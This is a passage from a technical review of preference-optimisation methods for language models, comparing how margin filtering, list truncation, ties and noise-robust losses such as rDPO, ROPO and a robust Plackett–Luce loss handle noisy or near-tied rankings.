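In a test of controlled text generation with batches of 32, DPO's outputs had an average reward of 1.55. Dropping one pair per batch raised this to 1.66, and dropping four raised it to 1.68. Dropping eight, a quarter of the batch, gave a smaller gain, to 1.64. The share of toxic outputs fell from 6.3% with DPO to 2.3% with the best version of RAPPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a benchmark for helpfulness and safety, RAPPO's helpfulness score of 0.693 was 35% higher than DPO's.

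RAPPO drops pairs with a high loss, which are not necessarily near ties. A high loss means that the policy's ranking strongly conflicts with the recorded order. This can happen because the label is wrong or because the policy has not yet learned the correct order. DPO would give these pairs its largest updates, but RAPPO removes them, much as the smoothed Mallows loss almost ignores them.

The first step also depends on length, because a long response nearly always has a lower probability than a short one. If a labeller wrongly ranks the padded answer B above the brief answer A, RAPPO can correctly drop the pair. But for the same reason, it can also drop a pair in which a full explanation is rightly ranked above a one-line false answer.

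### Are close comparisons the informative ones?

Close pairs are statistically more informative, which is an argument for keeping them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the Fisher information that one comparison provides about the score gap is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better response wins. This is 0.25 when two responses are equally good, 0.10 when their scores differ by 2, and 0.02 when they differ by 4. A filter that keeps only wide gaps therefore keeps the most predictable comparisons, whose results add little information about the size of the gap.

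Losing near ties to filtering matters most when many people compare the same responses to measure the gap between them. Preference training usually has one ranking per prompt, which is useful if following it improves the policy. If the true gap is g, the recorded winner is better with probability σ(g), and preferring it to the loser improves quality by g(2σ(g) − 1) on average. This improvement is 0.005 for a gap of 0.1 and 1.5 for a gap of 2, about 300 times as much, so filtering out true near ties loses very little.

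The harder cases are pairs that only look like near ties. Suppose response D copies the brief answer A but says that air scatters red light more than blue. D is false, and learning to prefer A would teach the policy something important. A reward model that misses the error will give the two responses almost the same score, and the filter will discard the list. A small score gap shows only that the labelling model could not separate two responses, not that they are equally good. If there is money for a better judge, this is a reason to send it the close pairs, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did with pairs like those their reward model got wrong.

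### Does the value of a pair depend on the model?

Even correct examples may not help every model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) argues that overly difficult preference examples hinder training. This supports filtering, but which examples are too difficult depends on the model being trained.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* by estimating the influence of each training pair. A pair has high influence when the change it would make to the model's parameters points in the same direction as the change that would most improve performance on a validation set. They then divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three equal groups by influence and continued training two small models on each group.

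The pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse at ordering new pairs. The pairs with the highest influence helped at first, but then the loss on new pairs rose, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle group gave steady improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the validation labels, which are also noisy, so a pair that matches them unusually well is not necessarily a good example.

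Calculating influence takes about 10 hours for 5,000 pairs on a model with one billion parameters, so Zhang and colleagues use two faster measures, which together took five minutes. One is the gap between the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. The other is how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on the validation set. Their method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps the pairs in the middle range on both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after DPO training, measured against each model before preference training.

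| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Best 64% by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Best 64% by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% chosen by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The best selection method used the model being trained. The pairs it chose differed from model to model, but overlapped more within a model family than between families. GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen. So a fixed filter, such as a margin of 0.5, may well suit one model better than another.

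But the table also shows that the reward-model filter beat both the full dataset and a random selection of the same size on both models, even though it did not take into account the model being trained. So a general filter can be useful without being the best one available. The results for the dropped pairs are harder to interpret. Training on them alone still made both models better than they were before preference training. Yet Llama's win rate was 9 points lower when it trained on all the pairs than when it trained without the dropped ones. Pairs can therefore improve a model on their own and still be worth removing from a larger dataset.

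### Can a filter catch its own labeller's biases?

Haldar and colleagues used one reward model both to rank the responses and to decide which rankings were clear. This filter removes rankings with close scores but keeps wrong rankings with large gaps. Suppose a reward model scores padded responses too highly and gives the sky responses B, A and C scores of 3, 2 and 0. Every gap is at least 0.5, so the wrong ranking passes. If B had less padding and scored 2.3, the list would fail. The filter thus favours lists in which the bias is strong enough to separate the scores.

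The reward model in question, Skywork-Reward-V2, is less prone to this than most. RM-Bench tests whether a model judges content correctly when the style of the responses varies. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 was right 97.0% of the time on the easiest set and 86.5% on the hardest, where style favours the worse response. An earlier 70-billion-parameter model fell from 92.1% to 54.0%. Still, the Skywork model's error rate was more than four times as high on the hardest set, and its margin does not show this.

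Filtering with a different reward model, as Djuhera and colleagues did, works only if that model has different faults from the first. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a widely used test, were built on the same base model, directly or indirectly, or trained on very similar data. Two such models may agree because they share a bias.

Another response is to do without an external model. *ROPO* (2024) avoids what it describes as costly teacher models that are prone to misjudging rewards. It alternates between training the policy and weighting each sample by quality, with the weights summing to the number of samples to keep. RAPPO and LossDiff-IRM also get their signals from the policy or its reference model. But if most of the labels reward padding, a policy trained on them will learn to prefer padding, and the pairs that conflict with this preference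 will be the correctly labelled ones. Of these remedies, only human checking uses evidence from outside the models, which may be why it improved Skywork-Reward-V2 so much more than language models alone did.

### Keeping part of a list

A list with one near tie doesn't have to be discarded entirely. If only outputs A and B are close, both may still be clearly better than C, and the list can keep that information.

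The simplest option is to remove every response that is less than δ below the one ranked directly above it, which leaves all remaining gaps at least δ. When δ is 0.05, a list of eight responses with uniformly distributed quality has 2.4 narrow gaps on average, so about 5.6 responses remain. Filtering whole lists keeps only 3% of them, or 0.25 responses per list generated.

| List size | Whole lists kept | Average responses left after removing close ones | Lists with a clear winner | Lists with a clear top two |
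|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 3.4 | 81% | 66% |
| 5 | 33% | 4.1 | 77% | 59% |
| 8 | 3% | 5.6 | 66% | 43% |

The Plackett–Luce loss works unchanged on a shortened list, because under the model the order of the remaining responses follows the same formula with the same scores. Which response is dropped does matter, because always keeping the higher-scoring one favours responses that the reward model overrates. When only two responses have close scores, it may be better to choose between them at random.

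The second option is to keep all the responses and record a tie. With a pairwise loss, this means leaving out the tied pair. A list of five with one tie still provides nine of its ten pairs, and LiPO-λ already works this way when two labels are equal. With the Plackett–Luce loss, one can add up the probabilities of the orders that the tie allows. If A and B are tied above C, and the policy's implicit rewards are 2, 1 and 0, then

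P(A and B above C) = P(A, B, C) + P(B, A, C) = 0.49 + 0.22 = 0.70

The resulting pushes are +0.06 on A, +0.25 on B and −0.31 on C. Treating the doubtful order B, A, C as certain would change them to −0.55, +0.76 and −0.21, and training would push A down. Recording A and B as tied keeps the reliable information that C is worst, without ranking A against B. Large tied groups require extra computation, since four tied responses can appear in 24 orders.

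This treats the order as unknown. One could instead treat a tie as evidence that two responses are equally good, which would pull their scores together. Haldar and colleagues point to a generalised Plackett–Luce model that handles ties. It suits ties that careful people record deliberately, but it would be a mistake for response D, whose score was close to A's only because the reward model missed an error. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) takes a related approach for pairs. It trains on the ratings of the two responses as well as on which one won, so it can use the size of a narrow gap instead of deleting the pair.

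The third option is to keep only the top of the ranking and use a top-k loss. A clear top two requires only two wide gaps, one below each of the first two responses, so the share of uniform lists that qualify is (1 − 2δ)^K. For lists of eight, this is 43% instead of 3%. *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for this approach in ranking tasks such as search, on the grounds that users mainly care about the top results and that items further down often lack precise feedback.

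Some evidence also suggests that the top of the ranking matters most when training a model to write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the preferred response has the largest effect on DPO. In Tang and Feng's experiments, which did not filter by margin, recording the full order of five responses gave no clear improvement over recording the top two. However, top-k feedback does not help when the near tie is at the top. In the sky example, A and B are close and C is clearly worse, so recording A and B as tied, or removing one of them, would keep more of the reliable information.

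All of these options require knowing which outputs are nearly tied. A reward model's scores indicate this, though imperfectly, without extra labelling. A strict ranking from one person does not, so near ties can be filtered only if the labeller could record ties or several people ranked the same list. Allowing ties when collecting the data is much cheaper than ranking everything again later.

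## Training on noisy rankings without discarding them

Developers can keep doubtful rankings in the training data and change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. Researchers first developed such losses for pairs, where the only possible mistake is to record the loser as the winner.

### Corrections for flipped pairs

Suppose random mistakes flip a share ε of the recorded pairs. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO, mixes the losses for the two possible orders:

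(1 − ε) · L(recorded order) + ε · L(reversed order)

Here L is the DPO loss, and z is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. DPO pushes the two rewards apart with strength σ(−z), and smoothing reduces this to σ(−z) − ε. When ε is 0.1, the push falls to zero at z = 2.2 and reverses above that, so the policy cannot become very confident about any pair.

Smoothing does not correct for flipped labels. If people prefer A to C 88% of the time and mistakes flip 10% of the labels, A wins only 80% of the recorded comparisons. With plenty of data, DPO learns to give A an 80% chance of winning. Smoothing lowers that to 74%, which is further from the true 88%.

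Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) · L(recorded order) − ε · L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, this loss (rDPO) equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. It pushes each recorded winner with strength σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), where the second term adds 0.125 when ε is 0.1. Because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, these additions favour the right order on average, and A's chance returns to 88%.

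The correction makes training less precise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the policy's error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped and 5 when 40% are. Keeping the same bound would take 1.6 times as many pairs in the first case and 25 times as many in the second. The correction's extra push also never stops, so nothing limits the gap between two responses if the pair appears with only one label.

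*ROPO* instead reduces the influence of pairs on which the policy and the label strongly disagree, the ones that get the largest updates from DPO. The ROPO push is

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−z) · (1 + α σ(z))

where α is at least 1, and a larger α suppresses contradictory pairs more. The table compares the pushes for ε = 0.1 and α = 10. The pattern down each column matters more than the overall size, which the learning rate can change.

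| Winner's score minus loser's | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Only ROPO's loss changes the policy less when the policy strongly disagrees with the label than when it scores both responses equally. With this loss and ROPO's filtering, the win rate fell by at most 4% even when 40% of the labels were artificially flipped.

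### How the pairwise corrections compare

In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogues with randomly flipped preference labels. GPT-5.1 then compared each method's answers to 800 prompts with those of plain DPO. Each score in the table is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means the method was level with DPO.

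| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | Summaries, 40% | Dialogue, 20% | Dialogue, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Dr.DPO | 1.44 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.24 |

Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. The method in the last row trains a small neural network to set the weight of each pair. This training needs no clean labels, because its goal is to find weights that keep the policy's preferences the same after a prompt has been translated into Chinese and back.

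Reweighting depends on telling correct labels from wrong ones, which gets harder as the noise grows. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50.

Qu and colleagues also tried a fixed weight, σ(z), which is the policy's probability that the label is right. It did about as well as the learned weights in some settings and clearly worse in others. Multiplying DPO's push by this weight gives σ(z)σ(−z), which has the same shape as the push of the smoothed Mallows loss. The fixed weight beat plain DPO in every setting, which is indirect evidence that the Mallows loss also resists random flips.

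Label smoothing did better in *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trained LLaMA2-7B with 30% of the labels flipped. DPO had a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 60.5% for smoothing, 61.6% for Dr.DPO and 62.1% for rDPO. PORT's own method, which weights individual tokens instead of whole responses, reached 67.6%. On Qwen3-4B, smoothing gained only 0.6 points over DPO, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the model and training setup.

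Random flips may also make these methods look better than they would on real data, where mistakes are more common between responses of similar quality. At a noise level of 40%, Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that Dr.DPO beat DPO by 8.4 points when the flips were random, but by 5.0 when they depended on the difference in reward.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that Dr.DPO, a reweighting method, fails a formal test of robustness. The test requires a flipped pair's influence on training to approach zero as the policy's implicit reward for the recorded loser grows without limit.

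### Why rankings need a different correction

A pair can be recorded in only one wrong order, but a list of three has five wrong orders and a list of four has 23, so a flip rate alone doesn't describe the noise in a ranking. Swapping two neighbours is a different error from moving the worst response to first place, and a correction like rDPO would need the probability of each. For lists of four, that means a 24 × 24 table of probabilities, one for each combination of true and recorded order.

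Splitting a ranked list into pairs doesn't make the ranking errors independent, because one misplaced response can reverse several pairs at once. Wu and colleagues therefore had to choose particular kinds of error for their corruption experiment, and they designed a loss that does not require a model of the errors.

One way to train on noisy rankings is to minimise the worst-case loss. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a pairwise version. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer one response, then calculates the loss using whichever probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q makes the loss highest. If 60% of people prefer A to B and ρ is 0.1, the range is about 45% to 75%. This discourages the policy from becoming confident when people are divided. If the data contain only a winner and a loser, q is 1, the range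 has zero width, and the loss is ordinary DPO.

The robust versions' caution made them less effective than DPO on cleaner data. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DPO won 43.8% of comparisons on clean data, and the robust versions won between 40.3% and 43.2%. DPO also led with 30% noise. The robust versions led only with 60% noise, by 1 to 2 points, and that much noise reverses the average preference.

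### The robust Plackett–Luce loss

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole rankings. At first, the recorded ranking has a probability of 1. The adversary may move a share ρ of that probability to any other rankings, and the policy trains on the average Plackett–Luce loss that results. An average is highest when all the movable probability goes to the ranking with the highest loss, so

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · L(recorded ranking) + ρ · L(worst ranking)

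where L is now the Plackett–Luce loss. Finding the worst ranking could mean checking all the possible orders, of which a list of eight has 40,320. But the worst ranking is always the one that sorts the policy's current scores from lowest to highest.

To see why, write the loss of a ranking as

L = −(sum of all scores) + Σ log(total of exp(s(y)) over the responses still in the list), summed over the stages

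The first part is the same for every order. The second is largest when high-scoring responses stay in the list as long as possible. If a response ranks directly above one with a lower score, swapping them increases the total at the stage between them and leaves the other totals unchanged. Repeating such swaps sorts the list from lowest score to highest.

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the worst ranking is C, B, A, and its loss is 3.72. The recorded ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.72. If ρ is 0.1, the robust loss is

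0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 3.72 = 1.02

The next table shows how the correction changes the pushes on the three scores.

| Recorded order | Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | ordinary | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| A, B, C (correct) | robust | +0.16 | +0.07 | −0.23 |
| C, A, B (wrong) | ordinary | −0.40 | −0.51 | +0.91 |
| C, A, B (wrong) | robust | −0.50 | −0.41 | +0.91 |

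The correction weakens the pushes from the correct ranking but not the upward push on C from the wrong one. The pushes on C now cancel when 20% of the lists wrongly put it first, rather than 28%, so for a given share of errors the scores settle closer together. This limits how far the policy can go in fitting any ranking, right or wrong, but it does not identify bad labels.

For two responses, the robust loss is equivalent to DPO with label smoothing at ε = ρ when the policy agrees with the label. If the policy disagrees, the recorded order already gives the highest loss, so the robust loss is the same as ordinary DPO.

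### Results on corrupted rankings

Wu and colleagues compared the robust loss with DPO and the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss on the same corrupted UltraFeedback rankings. The table shows how much the robust loss changed Kendall's τ relative to the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss.

| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B, ρ = 0.05 | Qwen3-0.6B, ρ = 0.10 | Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0.05 | Qwen3-8B, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
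| Uncorrupted | −0.012 | −0.004 | −0.015 | −0.022 |
| Near-tie errors in 40% | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.008 | −0.015 |
| Near-tie errors in all | +0.018 | +0.002 | +0.005 | −0.003 |
| Top-rank errors in 40% | +0.008 | −0.007 | +0.008 | −0.028 |
| Top-rank errors in all | +0.035 | −0.003 | +0.043 | −0.027 |

With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss did better in all eight corrupted settings. It also did better in all six tests with corrupted data on two Qwen2.5 models. Most of these gains are small enough that each could be due to chance, but their consistency suggests a real effect. With ρ = 0.10, the Qwen3 results were worse in seven of the eight corrupted settings.

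On clean data, τ fell only slightly. With ρ = 0.05, it fell by between 0.002 and 0.015 on all four models. With ρ = 0.10, it fell on three and was unchanged on the fourth. On RewardBench, training on clean data with ρ = 0.05 raised the smaller Qwen3 model's score from 61.2% to 62.6% and left the larger one's at 62.0%.

The correction helped most when every list had the wrong response in first place, but even then it recovered only a small part of the lost performance. On Qwen3-8B, τ fell from 0.362 with clean rankings to 0.103 with corrupted ones, and the correction raised it to 0.146.

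Other methods that researchers call robust can amplify errors. Wu and colleagues also tested two versions of DPO that prepare for a worst-case mix of training examples by giving more weight to pairs with a high loss. When every list had a top-rank error, both versions scored below plain DPO on both models. Dr.DPO instead gives high-loss pairs less weight.

### Two responses against four

Wu and colleagues also varied ρ in their experiment with policies trained on their own responses, where a reward model ranked either two or four responses per prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to the dataset's preferred responses.

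| ρ | Qwen3-0.6B, two responses | Qwen3-0.6B, four | Qwen3-8B, two | Qwen3-8B, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 7.8% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| 0.02 | 10.2% | 10.5% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.05 | 7.1% | 9.4% | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| 0.10 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 25.8% |

Before this training, the models' win rates were 5.9% and 24.6%. Training with four responses and the ordinary loss therefore did not improve the smaller model and made the larger one slightly worse.

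With the ordinary loss, four responses did not consistently do better than two on other measures. The reward model scored the smaller policy's answers higher than the untrained model's 61.7% of the time with both two and four responses. For the larger policy, the rate was 67.2% with two responses and 65.6% with four. In GPT-4's comparisons, the combined rate of wins and ties was lower with four responses than with two for the smaller model (14.8% against 15.8%) but higher for the larger one (45.9% against 43.8%).

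With ρ = 0.05, four responses produced the best result on Qwen3-8B, 28.9%, while two responses with the same correction reached 27.7%. The correction accounts for 2.7 points of the 3.9-point gain over ordinary training on pairs, and the longer list accounts for the other 1.2. If GPT-4's ties also count, two responses score higher than four, at 48.8% against 48.0%.

Wu and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the correction makes longer lists more reliable. The Qwen3-8B results fit this interpretation, as ρ = 0.05 raised the win rate by 5.1 points with four responses and by 2.7 with two. However, the differences are small for the size of the test. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, where three prompts account for 1.2 points. The best ρ also differed between the models, at 0.02 for the smaller and 0.05 for the larger, and choosing ρ after seeing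 the test results overstates the gain.

A larger ρ made the policy better at ranking responses but not at writing them. On Qwen3-8B with four responses, agreement with the reward model's rankings was highest at ρ = 0.10, where τ was 0.265, compared with 0.243 at ρ = 0.05. But the win rate was 3.1 points lower at ρ = 0.10.

### Soft ranking labels

The adversary treats every recorded ranking as equally doubtful, whereas a soft label records how doubtful each preference is. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the training target for A is 0.6 rather than 1, and the push becomes 0.6 − σ(s(A) − s(B)). The push reaches zero when the policy gives A a 60% chance of beating B.

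Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, extends this to lists by turning reward scores into a target probability for each response:

target(y) = exp(R(y)/T) / Σ exp(R(y')/T), summed over the list

Here R is the reward model's score and T is a temperature. The loss trains the softmax of the implicit rewards to match these targets. If the sky responses have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and T is 1, the targets are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.19. At the start of training, the pushes are +0.09, +0.05 and −0.14. If a small error swaps the scores of A and B, their pushes swap too, but both remain well above C's. The same error has a larger effect under the Plackett–Luce loss, where the two swapped pushes are +0.67 and +0.17.

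Wang tested hard and soft labels on small synthetic networks, not language models. Each network had to find the best of four items in 12 tests, which combined four types of noise with three noise levels. Among the pairwise versions of ADPO, hard labels beat soft ones in eight tests. Wang suggests that when the noise is severe, soft labels near one half produce only weak updates, but warns that soft labels might work better when people really disagree. The best of three listwise versions, all with soft labels, had the highest score in seven tests.

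ADPO also beat the standard DPO baseline by 12% to 79%, but the comparison is unfair because only the ADPO models used a reference policy trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues compared seven losses on real summaries and got poor results with a similar softmax loss.

Soft labels need more information than a single ranking provides. Kim and colleagues say this information can come from several people's votes, repeated answers from an AI judge, the probabilities the judge gives to each verdict, or the scores of a reward model. A dataset with one human ranking per prompt has none of these.

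### Noise levels and systematic errors

The corrections work well only with a good guess of the noise level. If the true flip rate is ε and the developer sets it to ε′, rDPO trains towards a winning probability of

½ + (P − ½) · (1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′)

where P is the probability without flips. Take the earlier example, in which 88% of people prefer A to C and mistakes flip 10% of labels. Setting ε′ to 0.1 gives the correct 88%. Setting it to 0.2 gives 101%, which no policy can reach, so training pushes the scores apart without limit.

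Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held out from training. This can work even if the held-out labels contain random flips. With 10% of labels flipped, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 66%, so the better model still scores higher.

The ρ in the robust Plackett–Luce loss is harder to guess because it isn't the share of wrong rankings. In the corruption experiment, ρ = 0.05 worked better than 0.10 even when every list contained an error. The adversary reverses the policy's whole order, which is much worse than most real mistakes, so a small ρ is enough. A large ρ is harmful. On Qwen3-0.6B with clean rankings, τ fell from 0.291 with the ordinary loss to 0.126 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1, the recorded ranking has no effect on the loss, and the policy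 minimises the loss by giving every response the same score.

None of these methods can correct a labeller that consistently makes the same mistake. Suppose most people prefer a brief answer, A, to a padded one, B, but a reward model scores padded answers higher, so B wins 80% of the recorded comparisons. With an assumed flip rate of 10%, rDPO would train the policy to give B an 88% chance of beating A, making the error worse. The robust Plackett–Luce loss would narrow the gap but leave B ahead. Reweighting would give less weight to the minority of correct labels, and filtering by loss would discard them.

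Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a loss in which the chance that a label is flipped depends on the pair being compared. In principle, this could describe a labeller that makes more mistakes on padded answers. But people who really like padding and a labeller that wrongly favours it can produce the same labels, so a loss that uses only those labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

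Telling them apart requires some labels from a more reliable source. Qu and colleagues learned the weights for their pairs from a small set of clean labels, and the results were about as good as with their translation test. But the errors in that experiment were random flips, so it does not show how much clean labels would help against a consistent bias.
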